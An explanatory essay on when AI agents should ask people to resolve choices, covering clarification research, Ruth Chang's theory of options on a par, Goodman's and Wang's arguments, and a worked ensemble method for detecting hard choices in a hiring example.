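# How AI systems can ask people to settle hard choices

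## Three reasons a system may not know what to choose

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for people using tools that let it search files, run code, send messages or make bookings. People seldom foresee every choice a task contains, so the agent eventually reaches one that its instructions leave open. It can then decide for itself or ask someone. A needless question wastes a person's time, and a wrong guess can spoil the work. Research on when and how a system should ask comes from engineering and philosophy. Engineers study clarification questions, which a system asks to learn a missing fact or a wish the person has not stated. Philosophers study hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good, even when the person choosing knows all the relevant facts.

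Suppose an agent helps a university committee fill a teaching and research post. It reads the applications, arranges the interviews and drafts a recommendation. Two finalists remain, one the stronger researcher and the other the stronger teacher. At different points, the agent does not know whether the post requires a teaching licence, whether the committee wants the interviews in person, or which finalist to recommend. It could ask the committee each time, but the answer to the first question is in a document, the members already know the answer to the second, and the third may not have an answer yet.

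### A missing fact and an unstated wish

The university's regulations settle the licence question, whatever anyone wants and even if the whole committee misremembers the rule, so the agent should check them before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search the records, ask the person, or continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing information. For example, a programmer's agent may be about to ask how a piece of software should behave when the answer is already in the tests.

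In their model each failed search makes the next one less promising. Let p be the probability that the records hold the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p at 0.8 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 40% chance of success, the second 33% and the fourth only 17%. An agent that has searched the regulations three times without finding a rule on licences has some reason to write to the personnel office.

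The committee members already have a preference about whether to hold the interviews in person or online, and that preference determines the correct answer. Wang and colleagues point out that people's emails, calendars and notes often record their preferences, so the system may be able to find the answer there. If it can't, only the committee can provide it.

*LHAW* (2026) sorts these gaps more finely, dividing what instructions leave out into goals, constraints, inputs and context. The categories came from studying how agents failed on 33 tasks. When information about the expected output was missing, agents produced work that was correct on some reading of the instructions but did not fully meet the user's needs. When context was missing, they made systematically wrong assumptions. Someone could have written all four kinds of information into the instructions.

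Sometimes, though, people cannot yet say what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a person buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe, and so cannot say what depth to look for. The researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent and asked them about ten of the sweater's features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. After seeing the examples they asked for, people could state a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation, in 75%. The study does not show whether people in the remaining cases needed more information or had no preference.

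### When no preference is settled

Now suppose the agent has found the rule on licences, learned how the committee wants to hold the interviews, and collected the finalists' publications, teaching evaluations and references. The members have read everything and told the agent that they care about both research and teaching. They still do not judge either finalist to be better, and no member is hiding a preference.

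The philosophical literature often illustrates this situation with a student who came to Jean-Paul Sartre for advice during the Second World War. As Sartre (1946) tells it, the student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student badly wanted to avenge him. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. He was also unsure what would happen if he left, since he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2026) supposes instead that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. The choice would still be hard, because the difficulty lies in how to weigh such different values against each other.

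Philosophers call the two options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word in this sense, as Wang does. Incommensurable options violate completeness, an axiom of standard decision theory that says that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) uses the word more loosely, for things that have no common unit of measurement. In that sense, a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement are incommensurable, although the achievement is plainly worth more.

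Incommensurable options are easy to mistake for equal ones, because in both cases the chooser finds neither better. Philosophers use the small-improvement test to tell them apart. If two options are equal, any improvement to one, however slight, makes it the better choice. For example, if the committee can hold its interviews in either of two identical rooms at the same price, and the owner of one takes five pounds off, that room becomes the better choice.

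The student's choice is different because a small improvement to one option does not settle it. He finds neither joining the Free French (A) nor staying with his mother (B) better. If joining would let him contribute slightly more to the fight (A+), he would prefer A+ to A without hesitation, but he would be as torn between A+ and B as he was before. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B as well, because it is better than A. So A and B are not equal, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable. Chang adds that every step of the argument must compare the options in the same respect. Otherwise the improvement might be something that never mattered to the choice, such as an extra dollar.

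The committee can run the same test. While it deliberates, a journal accepts one more paper by the stronger researcher. Had the finalists been tied, that paper would decide the appointment. A committee that hears the news and is still undecided was not facing a tie. (A large improvement, say a major international prize, might well decide it.)

A choice between research and teaching can still be easy. If one finalist published slightly less than the other but taught far better, the committee might have no trouble choosing. Wang stresses that incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the objectives behind them. Hard choices can also be minor. His other example is whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where tossing a coin seems appropriate, as it would not for Sartre's student.

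Some philosophers object that the test shows only a lack of knowledge. On their view, one option is always better or the two are equal, and people just don't know which. Chang answers that someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to them at that moment. They may find neither better, and may still not prefer the pie to the sorbet after whipped cream improves the pie. It is hard to see what further fact about their own taste they could be missing. This reply is weaker for appointments, because no committee member has that kind of authority over which finalist would serve the university better. There, Chang answers that choosers need only enough confidence to act on, and that they can sometimes have that much confidence that the options are not equal and neither is better.

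Others, most influentially John Broome, attribute these cases to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the researcher is the better candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of this view argue that the small-improvement test cannot rule it out. Chang objects that if the matter were merely indeterminate, it would always be rational to settle it however one liked, which does not seem true of hard choices.

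A system can decide whether to ask without settling this dispute. On each of these views, the committee can have every obtainable fact and still have no preference to report, so a question that assumes it has a preference will not reveal one.

### The steps of a system that asks

To have a person settle a hard choice, a system has to notice the difficulty, decide whether to ask, choose whom to ask and how to word the question, receive an answer, and use it. It can go wrong at any of these steps.

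Many failures happen at the first step, where the agent has to notice a gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests AI research agents on incomplete requests, sorts their responses into three classes. In the interview example, the agent might ask the committee which form it wants, state that it is assuming online interviews and book them, or book them without any sign that it noticed a choice. The first step also includes working out whether the missing piece is a fact, a wish or a settled preference, because that determines what sort of question would help. The agent then has to judge whether asking is worthwhile, which depends on the value of information, meaning how much better its choice is likely to be with an answer.

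Whom to ask also depends on the gap. The personnel office can confirm the rule on licences, and the committee's chair can probably say how the members want to hold the interviews. The choice between the finalists belongs to the whole committee. Sartre observed that a person who consults a priest of the resistance, or a priest who collaborates, already knows more or less what advice to expect, so that "to choose an adviser is nevertheless to commit oneself by that choice". The same applies to any system that has several people it could ask. An agent that asks only the director of research about the finalists has already partly answered the question.

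The AI company Anthropic's developer documentation describes how its model, Claude, asks people to choose between options. Claude writes one to four questions, each with two to four options. The developer's application displays them and returns the label of the option the person selects. Developers can also let people type their own answers. The format suits the interview question ("in person" or "online") better than the choice between finalists, where a member with no preference can still click on a name and send the same label as a member with a firm preference.

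Approval prompts look similar on the screen, but the agent has already chosen an action, such as emailing the unsuccessful candidates, and a person allows or refuses it. The same documentation distinguishes the two, although both pause the agent until a reply arrives. A person who refuses can explain why or suggest an alternative, but the agent has not asked what they want. People also tend to approve these prompts, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

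People can also watch an agent work and interrupt it, but they then have to notice mistakes themselves. A committee member can stop the agent from booking online interviews only if they are watching at the time and recognise the mistake.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code stopped in a sample of half a million completed turns, with Claude itself classifying the reasons. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, in 12% to request missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. The 35% could include any of the three situations, since a programmer who must choose between two designs may have a rule on file, a preference they never mentioned, or no settled view. The figures therefore cannot show how often agents meet hard choices.

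### What engineers and philosophers have studied

Most engineering work deals with missing facts and unstated wishes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from computer scientist Eric Horvitz's principles for software design, under which a program should allow for uncertainty about a user's goals and use dialogue to resolve it, while considering the drawbacks of asking. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks a question only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the "latent user goal" and improve its use of tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) surveys earlier tests of whether models ask for clarification and groups its own scenarios of missing parameters and ambiguous specifications with them. This work generally assumes that a right answer exists before the agent asks and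 that a good question will reveal it.

Most of the work on the third situation is by philosophers. Chang argues that the options in such a choice are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, adopts her view and argues that AI can find information and, where the relevant data exist, predict what a person would prefer. This help makes easy choices faster and more accurate. When the options are on a par, it does not determine which one is rational, but talking with an AI system may help a person commit to one of them.

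A few engineers have partly addressed this problem by modelling users whose preferences are still forming. Saracay and colleagues simulate such a shopper, but the shopper has a target item from the start, and the agent's explanations only make the shopper aware of which features matter. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) comes closer. Its simulated users cannot say what they intend until the assistant brings up relevant possibilities, but the assistant can only bring out intentions the user was already disposed towards. The paper acknowledges that real people may start with no direction and form their intentions entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over those intentions.

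## Ruth Chang's case for asking people about hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang proposes that a machine should recognise when options are on a par and ask a person to choose. The person may have no preference to report and has to form one. In the more usual proposals for keeping humans involved in a machine's decisions, people either approve the decisions or provide information. For example, a soldier can call off an autonomous weapon, or a learning system can infer what people value from what they do.

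Chang accepts that machines will make choices for people and asks which of those choices they should hand back. She disagrees with some technologists, who want machines only to advise. She doubts that any government could enforce that limit, and algorithms already choose the news people read and decide who qualifies for a mortgage.

### The argument

Her argument has five premises:

1. Two options can be on a par, which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.
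2. Current AI designs allow only for better, worse and equal.
3. Under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, it is always "intrinsically permissible" to choose at random.
4. Between options on a par, it never is.
5. People face choices between options on a par, and machines that choose for people should align with their values.

Chang concludes that a machine should recognise these choices and, in words that Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input".

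To explain parity, Chang asks in *Hard Choices* whether the difference in value between two options favours one of them, and whether it is greater than zero. Lemon sorbet tastes better than mud, so that difference favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The difference between sorbet and apple pie favours neither, but it is not zero, because the two are delicious in such different ways. Options are on a par when they have very different qualities but belong to the same "neighborhood" of value. For example, two student essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed, the other because it is well written but only repeats the lectures. A thimbleful of sorbet and a generous slice of pie are not in the same neighbourhood, so choosing between them is easy.

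Chang matches each way of comparing two options, A and B, with a fitting response:

| How A and B compare | Does the difference favour one? | Is it greater than zero? | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes | Choose A |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either, for instance by tossing a coin |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | – | Take either, without guidance from reason |

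"Incomparable" here means that no comparison holds at all. Incommensurable options, in Wang's sense, include both incomparable options and options on a par.

A single score cannot represent parity. The university committee's two finalists, the stronger researcher and the stronger teacher, may be on a par both before and after a journal accepts another of the researcher's papers, even though the extra paper makes the researcher a better candidate. A system that scores candidates has to give the researcher a higher score after the acceptance, so the finalists cannot tie both times, and the system will rank one above the other at least once.

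In a 2025 talk that Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang described how engineers deal with such trade-offs. Some use a stand-in for what they want, such as how closely an applicant's CV resembles those of successful employees. Others give each criterion a weight and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. In both cases the machine can only choose option A, choose option B or declare them equal.

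Chang grants that some sophisticated designs allow for uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness, so her case for a new design depends heavily on the claims about choosing at random. She calls a random choice "intrinsically permissible" when it is permissible because of how the options compare, leaving aside considerations such as saving time. Under uncertainty, she says, a person is in effect choosing between two black boxes. Incomparable options are outside the scope of rational choice, so the person may take either. If a word such as "better" is vague, the person may make it precise however they like. In all these cases a machine could choose at random without consulting anyone. If it could do the same with options on a par, it would have no special reason to stop and ask.

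### What the person does

Most reasons for a choice come from facts about the options, such as a finalist's publications or teaching evaluations. Chang calls these given reasons. When the given reasons are on a par, she argues, a person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option. Someone torn between philosophy and law may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement then counts in favour of philosophy in a way it did not before, and philosophy may become the better career for that person.

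Unlike a promise, a commitment of this sort doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. People can also drift, which means taking an option without committing to it. For example, they may go into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please their parents. Chang regards drifting as rational too, though in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says it "would be a shame".

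On this account, predicting what someone would commit to cannot replace asking them. According to Cheng, Chang argued that a machine's values will drift away from a person's if it acts on a commitment the person never made. Suppose the committee's agent correctly predicts that the members would commit to teaching if anyone asked. It recommends the teacher and gives teaching more weight in next year's appointments. But the members have not made that commitment, so the agent will treat as settled some choices they would still find hard.

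Cherwell's interviewer objected that such a machine would go wrong only in hard cases, where neither option is a mistake anyway. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who choose their child's profession, spouse and city. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. The reply is convincing for careers and marriages but applies less directly to a university appointment, where the committee is deciding what the university should value rather than how its members will live.

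Chang developed her theory for a single chooser, so applying it to groups raises a further problem. If three members of the committee commit to teaching and two to research, a vote produces a decision, but the committee may not have committed to anything. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), extend parity to choices that involve several stakeholders. They say that such choices in AI development require deliberation about values, and they draw attention to who has or seeks power over the outcome. A system that brings a hard choice to a group has to deal with struggles over power as well as with the options.

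Critics can also dispute that commitment creates reasons at all. Chang criticises the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over a banana even though the two are incomparable. She replies that if the desire already counted when the person compared the fruits, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, he has changed the choice. A critic could say the same about the committee, which had considered the teacher's talent before committing to it. Chang answers that one fact can supply two reasons if one has its source in the facts and the other in the person's will. Those who doubt that the will can be a source of reasons will say that the committee simply picked the teacher.

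### The Parity Model project

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead an attempt to turn the theory into software. The project is called *AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model*, according to Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. A UK government grant for AI safety research funds the project, and the team includes engineers, a researcher from Google DeepMind and the logician Kit Fine, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. They want to replace the assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another with a mathematical framework that includes parity.

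Recruitment is one of the main examples. Developers would program the system with criteria for a good candidate, and it would alert the hiring committee when a hard choice arose. The members would then clarify which values matter most in that situation. Their answer would settle the appointment and also change how the system treats later candidates, so the question matters more than the members may realize.

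The team is also prototyping an app that uses a large language model to help with personal decisions. A user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it is hard, goes through the values at stake and invites the user to make a commitment that would resolve it. This resembles the help Villiger thinks AI can give, because the user still makes the commitment. But the order in which the app presents the values, or the commitments it suggests, could influence what the user commits to. A user who has drifted into the app's suggestion may also give the same answer as one who has committed.

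The Faculty of Law describes the project as a one-year initiative that uses simplified "toy" models. It reports no results, and the team does not appear to have published any by late 2026. In her February 2026 interview, Chang still described teaching models to recognise hard choices as an expensive task that lay ahead. There is therefore no evidence yet on how often such a system would flag the right choices, or whether committees would decide better with it.

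### When a coin toss is permissible

Chang's claim about uncertainty is too broad. Her image of two black boxes suits someone who knows nothing about either option, but people usually know something. Suppose the agent has to book one of two venues and thinks that A is cheaper with probability p. Whichever is cheaper, the saving is d. On average, booking A instead of B saves

(2p − 1)d.

If p is 0.7, that comes to 0.4d, and an agent that tosses a coin gets only half of it. Villiger describes expected utility theory as the prevailing standard of rational choice. Under that theory, people may pick at random only among options tied for the highest expected value. The agent can often also find out more.

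Chang could limit the claim to options that look equally good on the evidence. A coin toss would then be permissible, but she would hardly need that fact to distinguish this case from parity. The small-improvement test already does so, since a slight discount on one venue would make it the better choice if the two looked equally good, but not if they were on a par.

Epistemicists attribute every hard choice to ignorance. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without argument. Chang's main reply relies on matters where the chooser is the authority, such as desserts and pain. A patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year might judge that neither is less painful and that they are not equally painful. Chang extrapolates from such cases to careers and other important choices. An epistemicist can accept what she says about pain but refuse to extend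 it to appointments. If the epistemicist is right, the committee must make its best guess at an answer that already exists, and a commitment would not change which finalist is better. The agent would still have reason to consult the members if they were likely to guess better than it could, or if the decision was theirs to make.

Chang also rejects vagueness as an explanation, partly because hard choices are not about the meaning of words and partly because vagueness would always permit an arbitrary decision. But a philosopher who thinks that Sartre's student faces a borderline case of "better" can agree that he should not toss a coin, and conclude that vagueness does not always permit arbitrary decisions. Similarly, it may be vague whether a patient in intensive care is already dead, but surgeons who want to remove the patient's organs should not toss a coin to settle it. Chang could reply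 that something other than how the options compare, such as the surgeons' duties, forbids the toss, but her opponent could then say the same about the student. Intuitions about coin tosses therefore give little help in deciding between parity and vagueness.

Her view of incomparable options is also controversial. As Chang reads him, Raz thinks a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it, so choosing between incomparable options can be rational. Chang objects that people sometimes think about a hard choice and conclude that they have most reason to take one option, which would make no sense if the options were incomparable. On her reading, Sartre believed that no reasons or values exist before the student chooses, so reason cannot guide him either way. She thinks ordinary hard choices, such as those between careers, are different because people respond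 to them as rational agents.

The ban on tossing a coin between options on a par also seems too strict for small choices, such as the one between Lisbon and Barcelona that Wang would let a coin settle. Chang makes no exception for trivial cases, and in her interview she extends the ban to choosing between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream. One of her reasons is that each relation between options should have its own fitting response, and tossing a coin is the fitting response to equality. But two relations could permit the same response. The ban is even harder to defend because Chang considers drifting rational. She counts people who accept whatever haircut the salon is offering that day as drifting, and it is not clear what they have done that someone who tosses a coin has not.

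Chang and Wang may disagree less in practice than this suggests. Chang can let the traveller toss a coin to save time, since saving time has nothing to do with how the cities compare. But if convenience can justify a coin toss, an agent cannot tell from parity alone whether to interrupt anyone. An agent that books travel for a whole department could meet dozens of such pairs in a week. To decide which ones to ask about, it would have to consider how much depends on the choice and who is entitled to make it.

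### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman (2021) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from Chang's theory in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that there are some choices AI cannot and should not resolve.

To train a machine learning system, engineers need an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, many researchers assume that maximising such a number can capture any goal. Goodman replies that no number can express how two options compare if they are on a par, so this assumption fails whenever a person faces a hard choice.

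Goodman applies the point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by observing their choices. If Alice takes the apple pie, a machine that assumes she has complete preferences will infer that she thinks it at least as good as the sorbet. But she may think the two are on a par, or she may have had no preference until she chose. Goodman cites psychological research in which people gave systematically different answers depending on whether researchers asked them to choose between options or to price them, which suggests that people often construct preferences when asked.

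Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. He cites a survey that lists more than twenty definitions of fairness. One requires similar outcomes for women and men with similar characteristics, while another requires that women and men be equally likely to receive a positive outcome. He also cites a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm cannot in general satisfy three common conditions of fairness at once, even approximately, so someone has to choose between them. Goodman holds that certain definitions are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that delegating this choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

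The proof shows that the conditions conflict, but not that they are on a par. An employer may have good reasons to put one condition first in a particular setting. Goodman also relies on the claim that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, one with no single correct use. Even if he is right, some definitions may suit a given purpose better than others.

Goodman's argument about objective functions also leaves open whether a machine could recognise a hard choice. Engineers could train a system to label pairs of options, with "on a par" among the possible labels, and use the objective function to measure how often the labels are correct. Its single number would then describe the system's accuracy rather than rank the options. Reliable labels for training may be difficult to obtain, but nothing about parity makes such training impossible. Goodman's limit therefore applies to resolving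 hard choices, where it depends on Chang's view that only a person can make the commitment required. He seems to think machines could recognise hard choices. The Oxford Faculty of Law describes an early-stage project he leads to develop algorithms that would recognise the hard choices senior military commanders face and help the commanders work through them.

### Wang's criticisms

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, but he makes four criticisms of how they reach that conclusion and what they do with it.

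Wang first objects that Chang and Goodman are vague about technology. In his account, Chang does not specify which sort of AI she means, and Goodman discusses only supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning. Neither considers large language models, though Wang notes that Goodman wrote before the release of ChatGPT. An advanced model asked about a hard choice will probably describe it as hard and explain which option is better in which respect. This is a serious gap in Chang's claim that current technology "makes no room for hard choices", because a language model that writes such an answer is not obviously ranking the options by a score. Her claim may still hold for an AI agent carrying out a task, since a model that describes a choice as hard when asked about it may not identify the same choice when it comes up halfway through a task.

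Wang also finds no clear argument that machines ought to recognise hard choices. People have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring this. In some settings the requirement would be harmful, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Wang partly answers this himself by observing that AI agents are often more general than older software and work under less supervision. Another part of the answer is Chang's comparison with overbearing parents, made after the chapter appeared, which explains what people lose when something else settles hard choices for them. Neither point applies to the self-driving car, where the need for speed outweighs the case for asking, so Chang's conclusion that a machine should halt needs an exception.

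Wang's third objection is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of a person's reasons running out. He argues that this is the wrong standard for AI systems because they do not respond to reasons. A self-driving car may always choose to arrive late rather than take a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, but that does not mean it acts on the reasons a human driver would have. Chang can accept this because, in her proposal, the person responds to reasons and makes the commitment. The machine only has to detect that the person's options are on a par, which it could do without having reasons of its own. The objection would be stronger against someone who wanted the machine to resolve the choice itself.

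Finally, Wang complains that Chang and Goodman offer no constructive proposal. This seems inconsistent with the Parity Model, which has a design for recruitment and a prototype app, although neither has produced published results. Wang suggests using a group of models that weigh the objectives slightly differently and taking disagreement among them as a sign of a hard choice. This is also untested, and he presents it as a conceptual exploration, leaving open whether engineers could build it.

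## How a system can recognise a hard choice

Software that pursues several goals usually works by optimisation, searching for the option that scores best by some measure. A self-driving car's planner, for example, compares possible paths on safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Wang argues that a system designed this way cannot recognise a hard choice, whichever standard method its engineers use.

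### What optimisation leaves out

Scalarisation, a standard method, gives each goal a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Engineers who build self-driving cars adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives well. Wang points out that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

Suppose the university committee's agent scores its two finalists out of ten. The stronger researcher, A, gets 9 for research and 5 for teaching. The stronger teacher, B, gets 5 and 9. If research has a weight of w and teaching has the rest, their totals are

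A: 9w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 4w

B: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w.

When w is 0.5, both finalists score 7 and the agent reports a tie. At any other weight it reports a winner, and neither result corresponds to a hard choice.

Engineers can avoid weighting the goals by computing the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Wang describes a study of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance but lengthens transport. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, plotted the ones on the front and left the choice among them to policymakers.

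The front excludes options that nobody has reason to choose, but it contains easy choices as well as hard ones. Suppose a third finalist, C, scores 9 for research and 8.5 for teaching. B and C are both on the front, because B is still a slightly better teacher, yet few committees would struggle to choose between them. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The front also does not distinguish hard choices from ties. A bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges are both on the front, whether someone is exactly indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

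A system could also look at entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, but Wang concludes that entropy cannot distinguish hard choices from other even splits. With two options, a 50/50 split has an entropy of one bit, the maximum, while a split of 90% to 10% has about 0.47. An agent could be at 50% because it has not yet found out which of two venues is cheaper, because two interview rooms are identical, or because two finalists are incommensurable, which makes the choice hard.

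The developer would learn more by slightly improving one option and measuring entropy before and after, as in the small-improvement test. This works only if the model's probabilities change sharply with small differences in value. If they change gradually, they will stay close to 50% after the improvement, whether the options were equal or incommensurable.

### Comparing several weightings

As an alternative, Wang suggests a kind of ensemble, a group of models that weigh the goals slightly differently. Ensembles usually choose an answer by voting, but he requires the models to be unanimous and all their weights to be permissible. If every model puts the same option first, the system treats that option as better, and if every model finds a tie, it treats the options as equal. If the models put different options first, the choice is hard.

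For the committee, two models may be enough, one giving research a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The table also shows what a single model with a weight of 0.5 would report.

| Finalist | Research | Teaching | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| A, slightly improved | 9.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
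| C | 9 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.75 | 8.8 |

B wins by 7.4 to 6.6 at the lower weight and A wins by the same margin at the higher one, so the system marks the choice as hard. If A improves by 0.2 on both scores, the two models still rank A and B differently. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, while the single model's scores go from a tie to a win for A. C beats B at both weights, so the system can recommend C over B without asking anyone.

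A short formula shows how far this depends on the weights. Let r be one finalist's lead in research and t the other's lead in teaching. The stronger researcher wins whenever the weight on research is above

w* = t / (r + t).

A choice between two finalists is hard when w* lies inside the range of permissible weights, which here is 0.4 to 0.6. For A and B, w* is 4/8, or 0.5, so the choice is hard. The small improvement lowers w* to 0.475, which is still inside the range. A would have to gain more than 0.8 on both scores to move w* outside the range and win at every weight in it. For C and B, w* is only 0.11, so that choice is not hard.

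With more than two finalists, comparing them in pairs can give a different result from looking only for the winner under each weighting. Suppose that C has withdrawn and an all-rounder, D, scores 6.9 on both research and teaching. D beats A at a weight of 0.4 and loses to A at 0.6, while D loses to B at 0.4 and beats B at 0.6. By the pairwise test, D is incommensurable with both. But no weighting puts D first, because at least one of A and B always scores 7 or more. An agent that showed the committee only the winners would leave out D, who is no worse than either A or B.

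Comparing in pairs also fits some accounts of how people choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that explains various human behaviours. People first rule out any option that another option beats, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often partly at random. An agent that compares finalists in pairs can carry out the first stage and leave the second to the committee.

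### Permissible orderings

Wang takes the idea behind the ensemble from Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. They start from the view that one thing is better than another if people ought to prefer it. Often no single ranking of the options is the one people ought to have. Instead there is a set of permissible orderings, meaning rankings that it would not be a mistake to hold. Their definitions are:

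- A is better than B if every permissible ordering ranks A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally.
- A and B are incommensurable if the permissible orderings disagree about them.

Different orderings usually come from weighing the same criteria differently, as in the ensemble. Hájek and Rabinowicz add that people may permissibly disagree about how well an option does on a single criterion. Two members who watched A's trial lecture might reasonably score it 4 and 6, so a fuller ensemble would vary the scores as well as the weights.

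The definitions make exact ties rare. With two goals, options can tie under two different weightings only if they have the same score on each goal. So if more than one weighting is permissible, two finalists with different strengths cannot tie, though two identical interview rooms can. Hájek and Rabinowicz likewise think that "better" and "equally good" apply less often than people suppose, because people overlook small disagreements among the permissible orderings.

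They also treat incommensurability as a matter of degree. It is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. They find it a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier still to favour him over Schumann, and obvious that he was a greater genius than Salieri. If nearly all permissible orderings favour one option, they call that option "almost better". Suppose A gains 0.7 on both scores, so that w* falls to about 0.41. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 counts the same, 94% of the weightings now favour A.

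An engineer might want the agent to act on such a large majority, but that can go wrong over a series of choices. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three permissible orderings, each listed from best to worst:

- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three orderings rank option 2 above option 1, two rank 3 above 2, and two rank 4 above 3. An agent that switched whenever two-thirds of the orderings agreed would move from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Yet all three orderings rank 1 above 4, so the agent would end with something worse than it started with. The same thing can happen with any fixed threshold short of unanimity, given a long enough sequence of options. It cannot happen when there are only two goals and the totals are weighted sums, because the middle weighting always ranks two options the same way the majority does. It can happen with three goals, for instance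 if the committee also considers administrative work.

Hájek and Rabinowicz devised the model to address a puzzle in population ethics, the argument that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call degrees of incommensurability a step forward but argue that the idea avoids this conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Their objection is specific to the puzzle, so it gives no reason against using the model to compare job candidates.

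Philosophers who attribute hard choices to vagueness can use the same model. On their reading, each ordering is one way of making "better" precise, and when the orderings disagree, it is indeterminate which option is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz prefer their own reading but do not claim to have refuted the vagueness reading. The calculations are the same on both readings, so an ensemble would flag the same choices.

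### Who sets the range

Wang does not say who should choose the weights, although the results depend heavily on them. If the weights range from 0.48 to 0.6, the slightly improved A beats B at every weight and the choice is easy. If they range from 0.1 to 0.9, even the choice between C and B becomes hard, because B wins by 8.6 to 8.55 at 0.1. Whoever sets the range therefore decides which choices reach the committee. A supplier that wanted its agent to interrupt people less could narrow the range, and the committee would see only that the agent asked fewer questions.

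A record of which past decisions the committee found easy could help. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer a related question, about how much each permissible ordering should count, by working backwards from the value judgements one accepts. Suppose the committee once found it easy to prefer a candidate who led by three points in research to one who led by two in teaching. By the formula, every permissible weight on research must then be above 0.4. If it also found it easy to prefer a three-point lead in teaching to a two-point lead in research, every permissible weight on research must be below 0.6. A list of past appointments would not be enough for these inferences, because a committee has to appoint someone even when it finds the choice hard.

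Another difficulty is that a range of weights may reflect the agent's ignorance. The committee may have fixed the weight on research at 0.6 last year and recorded it in minutes the agent has not read. Or the members may have agreed that any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. The ensemble gives the same result in both cases, but in the first case the agent only has to read the minutes to learn that A wins.

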